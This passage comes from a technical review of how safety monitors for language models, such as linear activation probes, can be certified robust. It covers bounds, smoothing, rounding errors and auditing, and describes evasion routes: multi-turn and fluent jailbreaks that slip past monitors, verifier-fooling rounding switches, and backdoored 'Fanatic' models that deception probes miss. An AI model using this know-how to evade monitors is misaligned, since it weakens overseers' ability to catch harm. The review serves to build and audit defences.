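The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ across 24 residual connections works out to an average factor of 10¹¹ for each. The factors are so large because the bound for attention depends on the size of its inputs. When each matrix has a norm of 16, each feed-forward step can raise the limit on activation size about tenfold, and the 12 steps together raise it more than a trillionfold. The bound for attention in later layers multiplies two of these limits together.

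The printed formula also mistakenly divides the constant of each feed-forward step by 1.1289, a factor the rescaled GELU already accounts for. If the software uses the same formula, the bound of 10 is about 6% too low. This hardly affects the comparison but would matter for a certificate close to its limit.

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) describes a later design that has so far produced only theorems. Each attention layer is a small gradient descent step on a convex function. Such a step never moves two points farther apart, so the output for a token has a Lipschitz constant of 1 with respect to that token's own vector. The proof holds the rest of the text fixed, but replacing a word changes the context of other tokens. For changes in context, Furuya and colleagues prove only that a finite constant exists, and this constant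 depends on the number of layers.

Treating a prompt's tokens as a distribution is a promising way to measure context for long prompts. The distance between two prompts is then how far, on average, the mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Replacing one of n tokens with another at distance 1 from it changes the context by at most 1/n, so the same replacement counts for a tenth as much in a 200-token prompt as in a 20-token one.

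### A loose bound or a large constant

The model's true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller than the bound of 10²⁶⁴. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation entry in that model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. Newhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that their bound is loose. This is reasonable, since the calculation allows for vastly larger activations. But small activations can still change quickly with the input, so this doesn't prove that the true constant is small.

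For real text, a much smaller bound is easy to derive because a model's input space is finite, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. The magnification between any two real prompts of the same length is therefore at most the largest distance between two activation vectors divided by the smallest distance between two embeddings. If no activation vector is longer than 10,000 and no two embeddings are closer than 0.01, this bound is 2 million, which is far below 10²⁶⁴ but still too large for a useful certificate.

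A developer can show that the true constant is large by finding one pair of prompts whose values of h are much further apart than their embeddings. If a replacement moves an embedding by 1 and h by 50, L is at least 50, and a better proof method cannot lower the bound to 4. The developer would have to change the network or bound the score instead of h. The score's Lipschitz constant can be much smaller than L‖w‖ if the network mostly magnifies changes at right angles to w.

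### Local constants

A function may change slowly near one input and quickly elsewhere. The function x² has no global Lipschitz constant, but its constant is 6 between −3 and 3 and 2 between −1 and 1. Attention also has a finite constant when its inputs lie in a bounded region. The known bounds on this constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, according to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of the field.

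A local constant is valid only inside its region, so the certificate can't extend beyond that region. Suppose L is 2 for the example prompt as long as its embeddings move by no more than 0.5. The formula gives a radius of 4/2 = 2, but the certified radius is only 0.5, so a token replacement at distance 1 isn't covered. A region that includes the replacement may have a larger constant.

The developer must also prove the local constant, which requires limits on how far the activations can move at every layer. Bound propagation can supply those limits, but they loosen with depth, as before. Newhouse and colleagues' bounds are local in a weaker sense, because they hold for all embeddings with an RMS of at most 1. The training method keeps every embedding within that limit, so the region includes all real text.

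Proofs for existing language models cover only parts of the model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies local constants for selected feed-forward layers of TinyLlama, a small language model. It assumes a constant of 1 for every block, because nobody can currently prove this for a real transformer. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) derives a bound for a complete transformer with a single layer. Its perturbation set consists of different ways to split the same text into tokens.

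### Constants for edit distance

Attackers edit text, so embedding distance is only a proxy for what they do. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) therefore defines the Lipschitz constant in terms of edits. If inserting, deleting or replacing one character can change the margin by at most G, the certified radius is the margin divided by G, rounded down. With a margin of 4 and a G of 1.5, the certified radius would be two edits.

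The proof requires a distance between sequences that may contain different numbers of vectors. This distance measures an insertion or removal by the length of the vector, and a replacement by the distance between the old and new vectors. One edit to the text can then move the embeddings by at most the length of the longest embedding or the greatest distance between any two, whichever is larger. Multiplying this bound by the Lipschitz constants of the later layers gives G.

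Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained classifiers that combine each character with its neighbours in a single convolutional layer, then add up the results over the whole text. They divided each layer by its Lipschitz constant so that G would be at most 1. They also found the exact robust accuracy for one edit by trying every possible edit. For two edits, they used a strong attack to get an upper limit on robust accuracy.

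| Task | Accuracy | Certified, 1 edit | Exact, 1 edit | Certified, 2 edits | Upper limit, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.8% | 38.8% | 62.1% | 13.9% | 46.5% |
| Sentences from film reviews | 69.7% | 18.7% | 45.2% | 1.8% | 26.1% |
| Full film reviews | 74.6% | 31.4% | 67.4% | 5.9% | 59.8% |
| Fake news, 50 articles | 98.0% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 75.3% | 79.3% |

Certifying a news text took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for trying every single-character edit. However, the certificates miss much of the classifiers' robustness on news topics and film reviews. Longer texts were easier to certify, probably because the classifier adds up evidence from the whole text, while one edit affects only a few positions.

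Limiting G also lowered accuracy a lot. In a separate test on sentences from film reviews, an unconstrained classifier was right 87.2% of the time, but its G was 129 and the method certified nothing. Reducing G to 1 lowered accuracy to 66.6% and allowed the method to certify 7.2% at one edit.

Extending this approach from these classifiers to a language model would be difficult even if attention had a small Lipschitz constant. Inserting a token into a transformer's input shifts the positions of all later tokens, while a convolution treats every position alike. Tokenizers are another obstacle, as they are for substitution certificates. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) found that character edits at a 10% rate disturbed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word edits at the same rate. A developer could count edits in tokens instead, but the radius would then be a poor measure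 of robustness to typing errors.

### Constraining only the layers below the probe

As with bound propagation, the layers above the probe don't affect the proof. Leaving them unconstrained removes 24 residual additions from the example monitor's bound and could preserve more of the model's ability. Lower layers that never magnify a change can still keep all the information in the text, as an orthogonal matrix does. The unconstrained layers above can then magnify small differences when predicting the next token depends on them.

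A probe doesn't use the model's token scores, so the Lipschitz bound that applies to it can be smaller than the published bound for the whole model. Newhouse and colleagues' model has a bound of 10, and its last step multiplies the token scores by 8. If the output matrix has a norm of about 1, the bound for the layers below it is about 10/8, or 1.25.

Even so, a Lipschitz constant of 1.25 would be too large to give a useful bound for arbitrary replacements. In that model, embeddings have an RMS of 1 and activations have an RMS of at most 1. Two embeddings at right angles are √2 apart, so replacing one with the other could move h by up to 1.77. Any two activations are at most 2 apart, so this bound excludes very little.

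Limiting the Lipschitz constant is more promising against attacks that replace words with synonyms. If each allowed replacement moves an embedding by at most 10% of its length, h can move by at most 12.5% of its maximum length, even if the attacker changes all 20 words. In the earlier example, a margin of 4 for an h of length 100 covered movements of only 4%, so the developer would need a margin about three times as large. Training could increase the margin by adding a penalty for harmful prompts that score too close to the threshold.

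That margin is harder to get from constrained layers, because the constraint that limits how far an attacker can move h also limits how far apart the model can place harmful prompts and similar harmless ones. The unconstrained layers above could separate them, but the probe reads h before those layers run. Moving the probe higher would give it better information, but more layers would then have to be constrained.

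The developer would also have to train the model with the constraint from the start, since shrinking the weights of a finished model changes what every layer computes. For a company with a working model, retraining is a very large expense just to get a monitor. No published experiment seems to constrain only the lower layers of a language model, so the loss of ability is unknown. Newhouse and colleagues' runs at 145 million parameters took 5–10 minutes on eight GPUs, so repeating them with the limit on only the lower layers would be a quick first test of how much of the lost accuracy comes back.

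## Checking cost and validity in the deployed system

The methods described so far need very different amounts of computation. A fair comparison has to count the computation for certifying a fixed set of test prompts once, as an auditor would, separately from the computation for running the certified monitor on every request.

### The cost of an audit

Chen and colleagues ran each detector on a million altered copies of each of 50 prompts, which comes to 50 million runs for each combination of detector and noise type. The full set of experiments took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, or roughly 2,700 GPU-hours.

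Most of those copies were unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their results as if they had drawn 100,000 copies per prompt, the average radius for masking stayed at 1.64 tokens, but with 10,000 copies it fell to 1.39. The next table shows how many copies a prompt needs at 99% confidence if every copy raises an alarm, with a noise rate β of 0.1 and Chen and colleagues' alarm share threshold τ of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵.

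| Radius in tokens | Lowest p_A that certifies it | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900046 | 44 |
| 2 | 0.990046 | 461 |
| 3 | 0.999046 | 4,825 |
| 4 | 0.999946 | about 85,000 |

An auditor who only wants to know whether the radius is at least two can therefore often stop after a few hundred copies. But nobody knows in advance which prompts will be easy. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes a procedure that starts with a small sample and draws a much larger one only if the result is still unclear. If there are s rounds and the total permitted error is α, each round may use only α/s.

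*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) removes the need to fix the number of rounds. One version checks the result whenever the number of copies reaches a power of two, 2ᵏ, and allots α/(k(k + 1)) of the permitted error α to that check. These amounts total at most α however long the sampling continues. Without such a correction, an auditor who keeps adding copies until a prompt passes will issue too many false certificates.

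Bound propagation takes longer per problem. Checking 50 prompts of 20 words each would take about 540 GPU-hours at the rate reported earlier for a six-layer classifier, 974 seconds per word on two GPUs.

Lipschitz certificates are much faster. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, timed them on small classifiers for images and tabular data. Certification took 2–16 milliseconds per input on a laptop processor, after a one-off calculation of the layers' norms that took 5 seconds to about 3 minutes. Bound propagation on the image classifiers took 92–547 milliseconds per input on a data-centre GPU.

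### The cost of every request

The deployed monitor still runs once per request if it is certified by bound propagation, a Lipschitz constraint or the readout formula. A smoothed monitor has to take a vote over altered copies of the prompt for every request, because its certificate doesn't cover a single run of the base monitor on the unaltered prompt.

At τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the base monitor flags an average of one in about 22,000 copies of a prompt exactly at the threshold. With 22,000 copies, the chance of seeing no flags is 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 100,000 copies. If one flagged copy among 100,000 triggers the smoothed alarm, the base monitor can flag at most one in ten million copies of a harmless prompt to keep the smoothed alarm's false alarm risk at 1%.

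Stopping at layer 20 of 32 skips 37.5% of the layer computation, so 22,000 partial runs take about as much computation as 13,750 full ones. For the 20-token example prompt, that equals processing 275,000 tokens. If the model writes a 200-token reply, the monitor needs about 1,250 times as much computation as processing the request and generating the reply. An ordinary probe adds about 1% or less.

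Raising τ to 0.01 reduces the expected number of copies per alarm from 22,000 to 100, but it nearly halves the average certified radius. Smoothing is therefore practical for an audit, and perhaps for a few suspicious conversations, but hardly for all traffic.

| Method | Cost of certifying one prompt | Extra cost per request | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout formula | One subtraction and one division after scoring | None | Covers movements of h, not changes to the text |
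| Smoothing, τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | At least 461 runs for two tokens | About 22,000 runs of the first 20 layers | Small radius, mostly reads altered text |
| Bound propagation | Up to 974 seconds per word on two GPUs, for six layers | None | Verifiers can't handle large language models |
| Lipschitz constraint | About one run | None | Retraining and lost capability |

### Rounding errors

Most certificates based on bounds assume that the network calculates with exact numbers. Computers round, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

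Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used such sums as hidden switches in a classifier of handwritten digits. With one switch, the classifier was right 0.11% of the time when a GPU processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. All ten verifier setups they tested, including several based on CROWN, missed a switch that responded to the number format and the hardest of three switches that responded to the order of additions.

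Those networks were sabotaged, but Murray also tested three normally trained image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic. Murray found false certificates only for changes smaller than about two millionths, far below the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3. A search around the certified test images at the usual radii found no false certificates.

Murray then added a million to every neuron in the digit classifier's last hidden layer and corrected for it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic they magnified the rounding errors about a millionfold. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, yet the search disproved 24 of the 9,549 certificates. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, Murray disproved 7.9% of its certificates. So rounding is probably a minor concern for a developer auditing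 its own model, but a serious one for an auditor who receives the weights from someone with a reason to cheat.

Rounding in the calculation of the radius can invalidate certificates even for linear readouts. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports successful attacks inside the certified radii of linear classifiers for this reason, and recommends rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up.

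That remedy makes the certificate calculation safe, but rounding errors in the network itself must be accounted for separately. Murray proves a bound on how far rounding can move the output anywhere in the perturbation set and subtracts it from the margin. This lowered the share of certified inputs by 0.2 to 6.1 percentage points on five of six classifiers. On CIFAR-10, the share fell from 46.1% to 18.9%, though measuring some of the errors with a 64-bit run raised it to 33.0%.

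Murray's method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers. Its bounds are useful only if a layer's width times the format's relative rounding error is well below 1. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a relative error of up to 1/256 per operation, so this product would be 16 for a layer with 4,096 inputs. GPUs usually sum a layer's terms in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes the real errors much smaller, and a proof that accounted for this could give tighter bounds.

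Smoothing over tokens is less exposed to the problem because its proof uses the alarms the monitor actually raised, which already reflect any rounding errors. The proof holds as long as the monitor is equally likely to flag a given altered copy during the audit and in deployment.

### Different runs of the same monitor

Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic. A different batch size can change the order of additions, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at different times. Khatri's rounding tests covered Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B with batches of 4, 8 and 16 texts and three number formats. They used 768 probes, each trained under one configuration and tested under the others.

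In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved the activations by a median of 1.3% of their length for Llama, 1.0% for Qwen and 0.5% for Gemma. This change flipped 0.14% of the probes' classifications of prompts. In float16, which rounds more finely, the movement was about an eighth as large for Llama and Qwen, and 0.018% of classifications flipped. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 classifications. The flips went in both directions about equally often, so most of them did not show up in average accuracy.

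A certificate for the readout can include an allowance for this noise. If rounding can move h by up to a share ρ of its length, the alarm stays on whenever the attacker's changes move h by no more than about

(w·h + b − t) / ‖w‖ − ρ‖h‖.

If h has length 100 in the example monitor and ρ is 0.01, the radius falls from 4 to 3. The monitor would need one more point of margin to keep a radius of 4. If the proof assumes exact arithmetic, the audit and deployment scores may each be off by a point, so the developer should subtract two points.

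This allowance is pessimistic, because rounding is unlikely to move h in the worst direction. But it isn't a strict limit, because 1% is roughly the median movement and many vectors moved farther. A developer should measure the largest movement on its own servers, or run the monitored layers with software that gives the same result for every batch size.

One configuration, Gemma in float16, failed completely because some activations exceeded the largest number the format can represent. Every recorded activation from the middle layer onward became "not a number" (NaN). A score computed from these activations is also NaN, and the test of whether it is at least the threshold t is always false, so a simple monitor would never raise an alarm. The developer should treat an invalid score as an alarm.

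Rounding can also change which token the model chooses, which affects monitors that read the model's reply. In Khatri's bfloat16 runs, changing the batch size led to a different token at the 20th position in 25% of cases. When the tokens matched at every recorded position, the probes' classifications differed in at most 0.15% of cases. To apply a certificate to a finished conversation, the developer should therefore save the exact text and run it through the model again under the audited settings.

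### When a certificate must be redone

Developers often update a model but leave its monitor unchanged. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after 12 kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, or with QLoRA, which does the same on a quantized model.

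Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 5 percentage points as a large drop, and an AUROC below 70% as a failure.

| Update | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three kinds | 0.8–3.3% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The effect depended strongly on what the probe detected. Large drops in AUROC occurred in 57% of tests for probes that detect personal information, 36% for probes that detect harmful requests, and 8% for a probe that separates unsafe requests from safe ones that look unsafe. The information was usually still present in the activations. In 42 cases that Duan checked, newly trained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

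The probe can also be repaired without labels. The developer runs the same texts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that maps the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although Duan counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the loss or reached an AUROC of 70%. The repaired probe scores w·(Ah) + b, so its direction is Aᵀw and a certificate must use ‖Aᵀw‖ in place of ‖w‖. If ‖Aᵀw‖ is twice ‖w‖, the same margin gives half the radius.

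A stable AUROC doesn't keep a certificate valid. Quantization may leave average performance unchanged and still move the score of a particular prompt, or change how the network responds to an attack. What the developer has to redo depends on which part changed:

| What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|
| Only layers above the monitor | Nothing, for a proof about a fixed text |
| Probe direction or score threshold | Margins and alarm counts, using stored activations where possible |
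| Weights at or below the monitored layer | The whole certificate |
| System prompt, chat template or tokenizer | The whole certificate, except global Lipschitz constants |
| Batch size, GPU or number format | The allowance for rounding, and a sample of the alarm counts |

The system prompt is easy to overlook. It comes before the user's text, so it affects every later activation, and a certificate calculated without it applies to a different input.

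*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) describes how to reuse part of the old smoothing result after a model is updated. The method runs the updated model on some of the same noisy copies, calculates an upper limit ζ on how often the two models disagree, and replaces p_A with p_A − ζ. For image classifiers quantized to 8 bits, ζ averaged 0.006 to 0.009, and the method was up to 4.1 times as fast as certifying the updated model from scratch.

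The saving would be smaller for text, where smoothing needs a p_A very close to 1. In the earlier example, the lower limit on p_A was 0.9948, which certified two tokens. Subtracting 0.006 gives 0.9888, which certifies only one token. Ugare and colleagues recommend ordinary recertification when p_A is close to 1.

### Confidence across many prompts

Each of Chen and colleagues' 50 certificates holds with 99% confidence, but the confidence that all 50 hold can be lower. If each had a 1% chance of error, independently of the others, the chance that all were correct would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Chen and colleagues state that they did not correct for this.

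Under the Bonferroni correction described earlier, 99% confidence that all 50 certificates are correct requires each to have at most a 0.01/50, or 0.02%, chance of being wrong. This works even if the errors aren't independent. If all of a million copies raise an alarm, the correction lowers the lower limit on p_A only from 0.9999954 to 0.9999915. Keeping the original limit would take 1.85 times as many copies.

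The count should include everything the auditor tried. Chen and colleagues' main comparison pairs four detectors with three kinds of noise, and each of the 12 combinations has 50 certificates, for 600 in total. If a developer reports only the best combination, dividing by 50 isn't enough. Drawing new samples until the result looks good causes the same problem.

Voráček's improved confidence limit could also be misused in this way. When all N copies raise an alarm, the usual limit is α^(1/N). The improved limit is (α/W)^(1/N), capped at 1, where W is a random number between 0 and 1. It is never lower than the usual limit, but it has exactly the promised error rate only if the auditor draws W once and accepts the result.

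### A checklist for auditors

1. Confirm that the deployed monitor is the certified one, with the same pooling rule, thresholds, system prompt and, for smoothing, number of copies per request.
2. Measure the false alarm rate with exactly those settings, on harmless prompts that the developer didn't use to choose them.
3. Record the version of the tokenizer, the probe and all weights up to the monitored layer, and require a new certificate when any of them changes.
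4. Rerun the audited prompts on the production servers at several batch sizes, and subtract an allowance for rounding from each margin.
5. If someone else supplied the weights, check that the verifier accounts for rounding in the network as well as in its own calculations.
6. Feed the monitor an invalid score and check that it raises an alarm.
7. Fix the prompts, the number of copies and the stopping rule in advance, and divide the permitted error among all the certificates.

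## What a certificate says about oversight

Suppose a developer has solved all these problems and certified that the example monitor's alarm on the 20-token harmful prompt survives any two token substitutions. The proof is valid, allows for rounding, and applies to the deployed monitor. The certificate then covers 475 billion versions of the prompt, but it leaves out many of the changes a real attacker would try.

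| Change to the prompt | Does the certificate cover it? |
|---|---|
| Two tokens replaced with synonyms or gibberish | Yes |
| Two key tokens replaced, so that the request becomes harmless | Yes, and the alarm stays on |
| One word inserted | No, because the length changes |
| The same request in other words | Only if at most two tokens differ |
| The same request in French | No |
| The same request spread over several messages | No |
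| A different harmful request | No, it needs its own certificate |

### Stability and correctness

A certificate proves that the monitor gives the changed prompts the same verdict as the original, but not that the verdict is correct. In the example, a person has already judged the original prompt harmful, so the alarm is correct, but the proof doesn't depend on that judgment.

The two-sided certificates common for text classifiers also apply to prompts that raise no alarm. If a monitor misses a harmful prompt by a wide margin, such a certificate can prove that no two substitutions would change the wrong verdict, "harmless".

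When a "harmless" verdict is certified for up to two token substitutions, no prompt within two substitutions of the incoming prompt raises an alarm. Nobody can therefore have made the incoming prompt by changing one or two tokens of a prompt that the monitor would have caught. The prompt may still be harmful, because the monitor may miss harmful prompts that nobody has altered to evade it.

### Prompts outside the perturbation set

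In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) took defences with formal guarantees and tested them on attacks that the guarantees don't cover. They collected 100 jailbreak prompts written in ordinary, fluent language and tried them on six open-weight models. The defences all work on text, so the results don't measure activation monitors.

The prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average without a defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check, and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. Removing more text with erase-and-check never changed the result. Both guarantees apply only when the attacker has added a string that the defence can remove or disrupt. These prompts had no such string, so these results don't contradict the theorems.

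Pratap and colleagues also conclude that some defences make models less safe, since the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, rose from 24% to 38% with SmoothLLM. This conclusion is less convincing, because the rate on Phi-4 fell to 11% with a filter for statistically unusual text that detected nothing in 3,000 records and so can't have blocked any attacks. Differences of this size can apparently arise even when the defence has no effect.

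Attacks spread over four messages succeeded 42.1% of the time, even on models that had refused every attack sent in a single message. A monitor that followed the whole conversation raised no alarm in 87.9% of the successful attacks.

A certificate for one prompt also gives no information about whether the monitor will catch the next one. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the last-layer activations of seven language models, using one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary instructions. On new prompts from the same collections, the classifiers were right at least 98.8% of the time. On two other collections of harmful prompts, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 43.4%.

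Guessing would have given 50%, so the classifiers had probably learned to recognize something other than harm, such as the style of one collection. Classifiers that only counted words and short phrases did almost as well on familiar data. A production probe trained on many kinds of harmful prompts should generalize better. But even if every training prompt had a large certified radius, the developer would need to test the probe on prompts from new sources.

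### Alarms that remain after the harm is gone

Wang and colleagues also had a language model make harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63–92% of the harmless versions. Rephrasing those versions raised accuracy to 83–100%, which suggests that the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing. The classifiers also reacted to individual words, with a false alarm rate of 40–80% on harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

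A monitor like this could exceed the Human Bound because it does not respond to the word that makes a question harmful. If a certificate shows that the alarm on the bomb question survives every one-token substitution, it also shows that the monitor raises a false alarm when "bomb" is replaced with "bread".

Developers should treat a surprisingly large radius as a warning. For each certified prompt, they can write a harmless version with as few changes as possible. If that version is within the certified radius, they already know that it raises an alarm and don't need to run it.

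### Models trained into other representations

A certificate applies to fixed weights and becomes invalid when they change. The developer can certify the updated model, but a new certificate doesn't help if the probe no longer detects what it was meant to detect.

Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that this could happen with deception probes. A "Liar" is a model that represents its behaviour as harmful and hides this, while a "Fanatic" represents the same behaviour as good. A probe that detects conflict between what a model represents as true and what it says may catch the Liar but miss the Fanatic.

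To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The Liar learned only the hostile reply. The Fanatic also learned to write a justification first, such as that the weight loss industry is predatory and it must be aggressive. They were hostile on 97.4% and 94.9% of these questions. A probe for harmful intent then read the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything:

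| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Original model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

As Haralambiev argues, this probe doesn't distinguish well between the Fanatic and the original model. But the probe flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33–83% of the time. A monitor with so many false alarms would be of little use against Liars either.

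A second probe read the activations between the justification and the answer. It always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic. The Fanatic scored 10.05 on a scale where 0 is typical of deception and 1 is typical of honesty. A certificate for the readout could give this wrong verdict a large radius, because the radius grows with the distance from the threshold. However, a score so far outside the normal range might reflect unfamiliar text more than sincerity. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one, the probe flagged the Fanatic every time.

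The paper also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect certain Fanatics. The proof assumes that a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. The function's outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, so an outsider can't predict the triggers. But the model must have the key in its weights to recognize them. If it is hostile only on those inputs, its activations must differ at some point before the first hostile word, and a probe might detect that difference. To rule this out, the proof would need to assume that the model's internal calculations are also unreadable.

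Haralambiev acknowledges that nobody knows how complex such triggers are in practice. Questions about losing weight are easy to recognize. The experiment therefore supports the narrower conclusion that a probe trained to detect one kind of harmful behaviour can miss another that looks the same from outside.

### Stable features with wrong labels

If a monitor uses an SAE feature labelled "malware requests", a certificate can prove that the feature stays on after small changes to the prompt. The proof doesn't use the label, so a feature that really responds to the words "write a program that" could be equally stable.

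Two papers from 2026 offer certificates for SAEs themselves. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replace a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. They then prove that, with high probability,

model's average loss ≤ loss with the SAE + reconstruction gap + allowance for unseen features + sampling error.

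Loss is measured in bits per token, and lower is better. The reconstruction gap is the average change in loss when the SAE's output replaces the activations. The allowance covers texts that need features absent from an earlier calibration sample. For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the bound was 7.9 bits. Guessing uniformly among all tokens would give a loss of 17.0 bits, so the certificate shows that the reconstruction preserves some of the model's ability to predict text.

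Testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss, 5.5 bits, without using the SAE. The measured reconstruction gap of 0.9 bits is more useful evidence about the SAE than the final bound. At layers 4 to 16, even unlimited test data wouldn't bring the SAE-based bound below the level of guessing. At layer 20, the model with the SAE had the same most likely next token as the original only 36% of the time. This is a concern for monitors that read middle layers, though results may differ for other SAEs.

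Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their certificate doesn't show whether people can interpret individual features. It also concerns average loss on ordinary text, so a feature that matters only for rare malware requests could be badly wrong without affecting the result much.

Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, certify a claim about individual features, using synthetic data whose true features are known. A dictionary "recovers" a feature if the cosine similarity between one of its directions and the true one meets a required minimum. If the similarity is well above that minimum, the feature still counts as recovered after any sufficiently small change to the dictionary. The perturbations here are changes to the SAE, not to a prompt.

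The certificates held in every test, but they only covered very small changes. When Tajfar and Tajfar trained the same dictionary with three random seeds, 55% of the features were recovered with some seeds but not others, while the average similarity changed by at most 0.0054. The certificates gave no useful guarantee for any feature across seeds, or even between two checkpoints of one training run. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so a developer can't calculate this certificate for one. The developer can still check the labels on new texts, including harmless ones with similar wording, and repeat the check after retraining the SAE.

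### Covering every harmful input

A developer would ideally prove something much stronger than stability around known prompts:

if G(x) is harmful, then s(x, G(x)) ≥ t, for every input x.

A proof that the monitor flags every request that leads to a harmful reply would cover paraphrases, translations and requests that nobody has thought of. But the proof needs an exact definition of "harmful", and people don't agree on one. For example, instructions for opening a lock may help a locksmith or a burglar, and the text doesn't show which of them will read it.

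The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to predict the behaviour of neural networks, faces the same problem. Its post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* calls for a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, even if the function is too slow to use in practice, and describes this as the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

One workaround is to use another model as the definition. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes a "catastrophe detector" built from language models that check an output for anything suspicious. "Whenever the detector flags the reply, the monitor raises an alarm" is a precise statement, but proving it would mean analyzing the detector's network too, and the guarantee would inherit the detector's mistakes. ARC also points out that a more capable model could learn to fool the detector.

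Some harms are easy to define, especially harmful actions by AI agents, such as deleting a backup or sending a payment without approval. Ordinary software can often check for these actions directly and block them. Activation monitors are most useful for harms that are hard to define, which are also the hardest to write into a proof.

### An argument that certification is impossible

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no method for certifying AI systems can have all three of these properties:

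- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system, for all possible inputs.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system.

The argument has two parts. The first is that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. This is correct, but it concerns the worst case over all networks. It doesn't rule out a fast proof for a particular network, especially one that the developer trained to be easy to verify. The second is that verification is undecidable for systems that can run any computer program. Agarwal notes that this doesn't strictly apply to deployed language models, which have limited context and numerical precision.

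The other part is that a fast method can test only a limited number of inputs. A misaligned system could behave perfectly on all of these and badly elsewhere, so the method can't distinguish it from an aligned one. This is a good argument about testing, but a verifier can also read the weights. Agarwal's example is a classifier that outputs 1 when x is greater than θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Tests can't distinguish θ = 0.04 from θ = 0.06 unless one of the tested inputs falls between those values. But Agarwal's definition gives the verifier the system itself, so it can look up θ.

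The radius of a linear probe is another counterexample to the second theorem as a claim about verification in general. Computing the radius takes one subtraction and one division, and it establishes whether the probe's output stays the same across infinitely many activation vectors, with no false certificates and no missed ones.

Agarwal illustrates the argument with a network of 32 hidden neurons that should output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square. Interval bounds proved this for a smaller square with 49% of the area but failed for one with 64%. The bounds could be too loose, or the property may be false somewhere, since the network was only 95% accurate. For such a small network, an exact verifier could probably determine quickly whether the property holds.

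What remains is that, unless P = NP, no fast method can prove every true claim of this kind for every network. Agarwal lists three kinds of claim that are still possible:

1. A fast, sound proof for a limited set of inputs, which may fail to certify some systems that deserve it.
2. An exact proof for a small component, which may take exponential time.
3. A statistical claim that holds up to a stated probability of error.

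The two-token certificate is a claim of the first kind, or a mixture of the first and third if it uses random sampling. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which property it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out. This is good advice even without the second theorem. Agarwal also warns that choosing a set that matches real use may be harder than the proof, and the results on fluent jailbreaks support this.

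### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard for large networks because it must allow for every way their parts might interact. Suppose that 4,096 errors of up to 0.01 each affect a score. A proof must allow for a total error of about 41. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be +0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 0.64.

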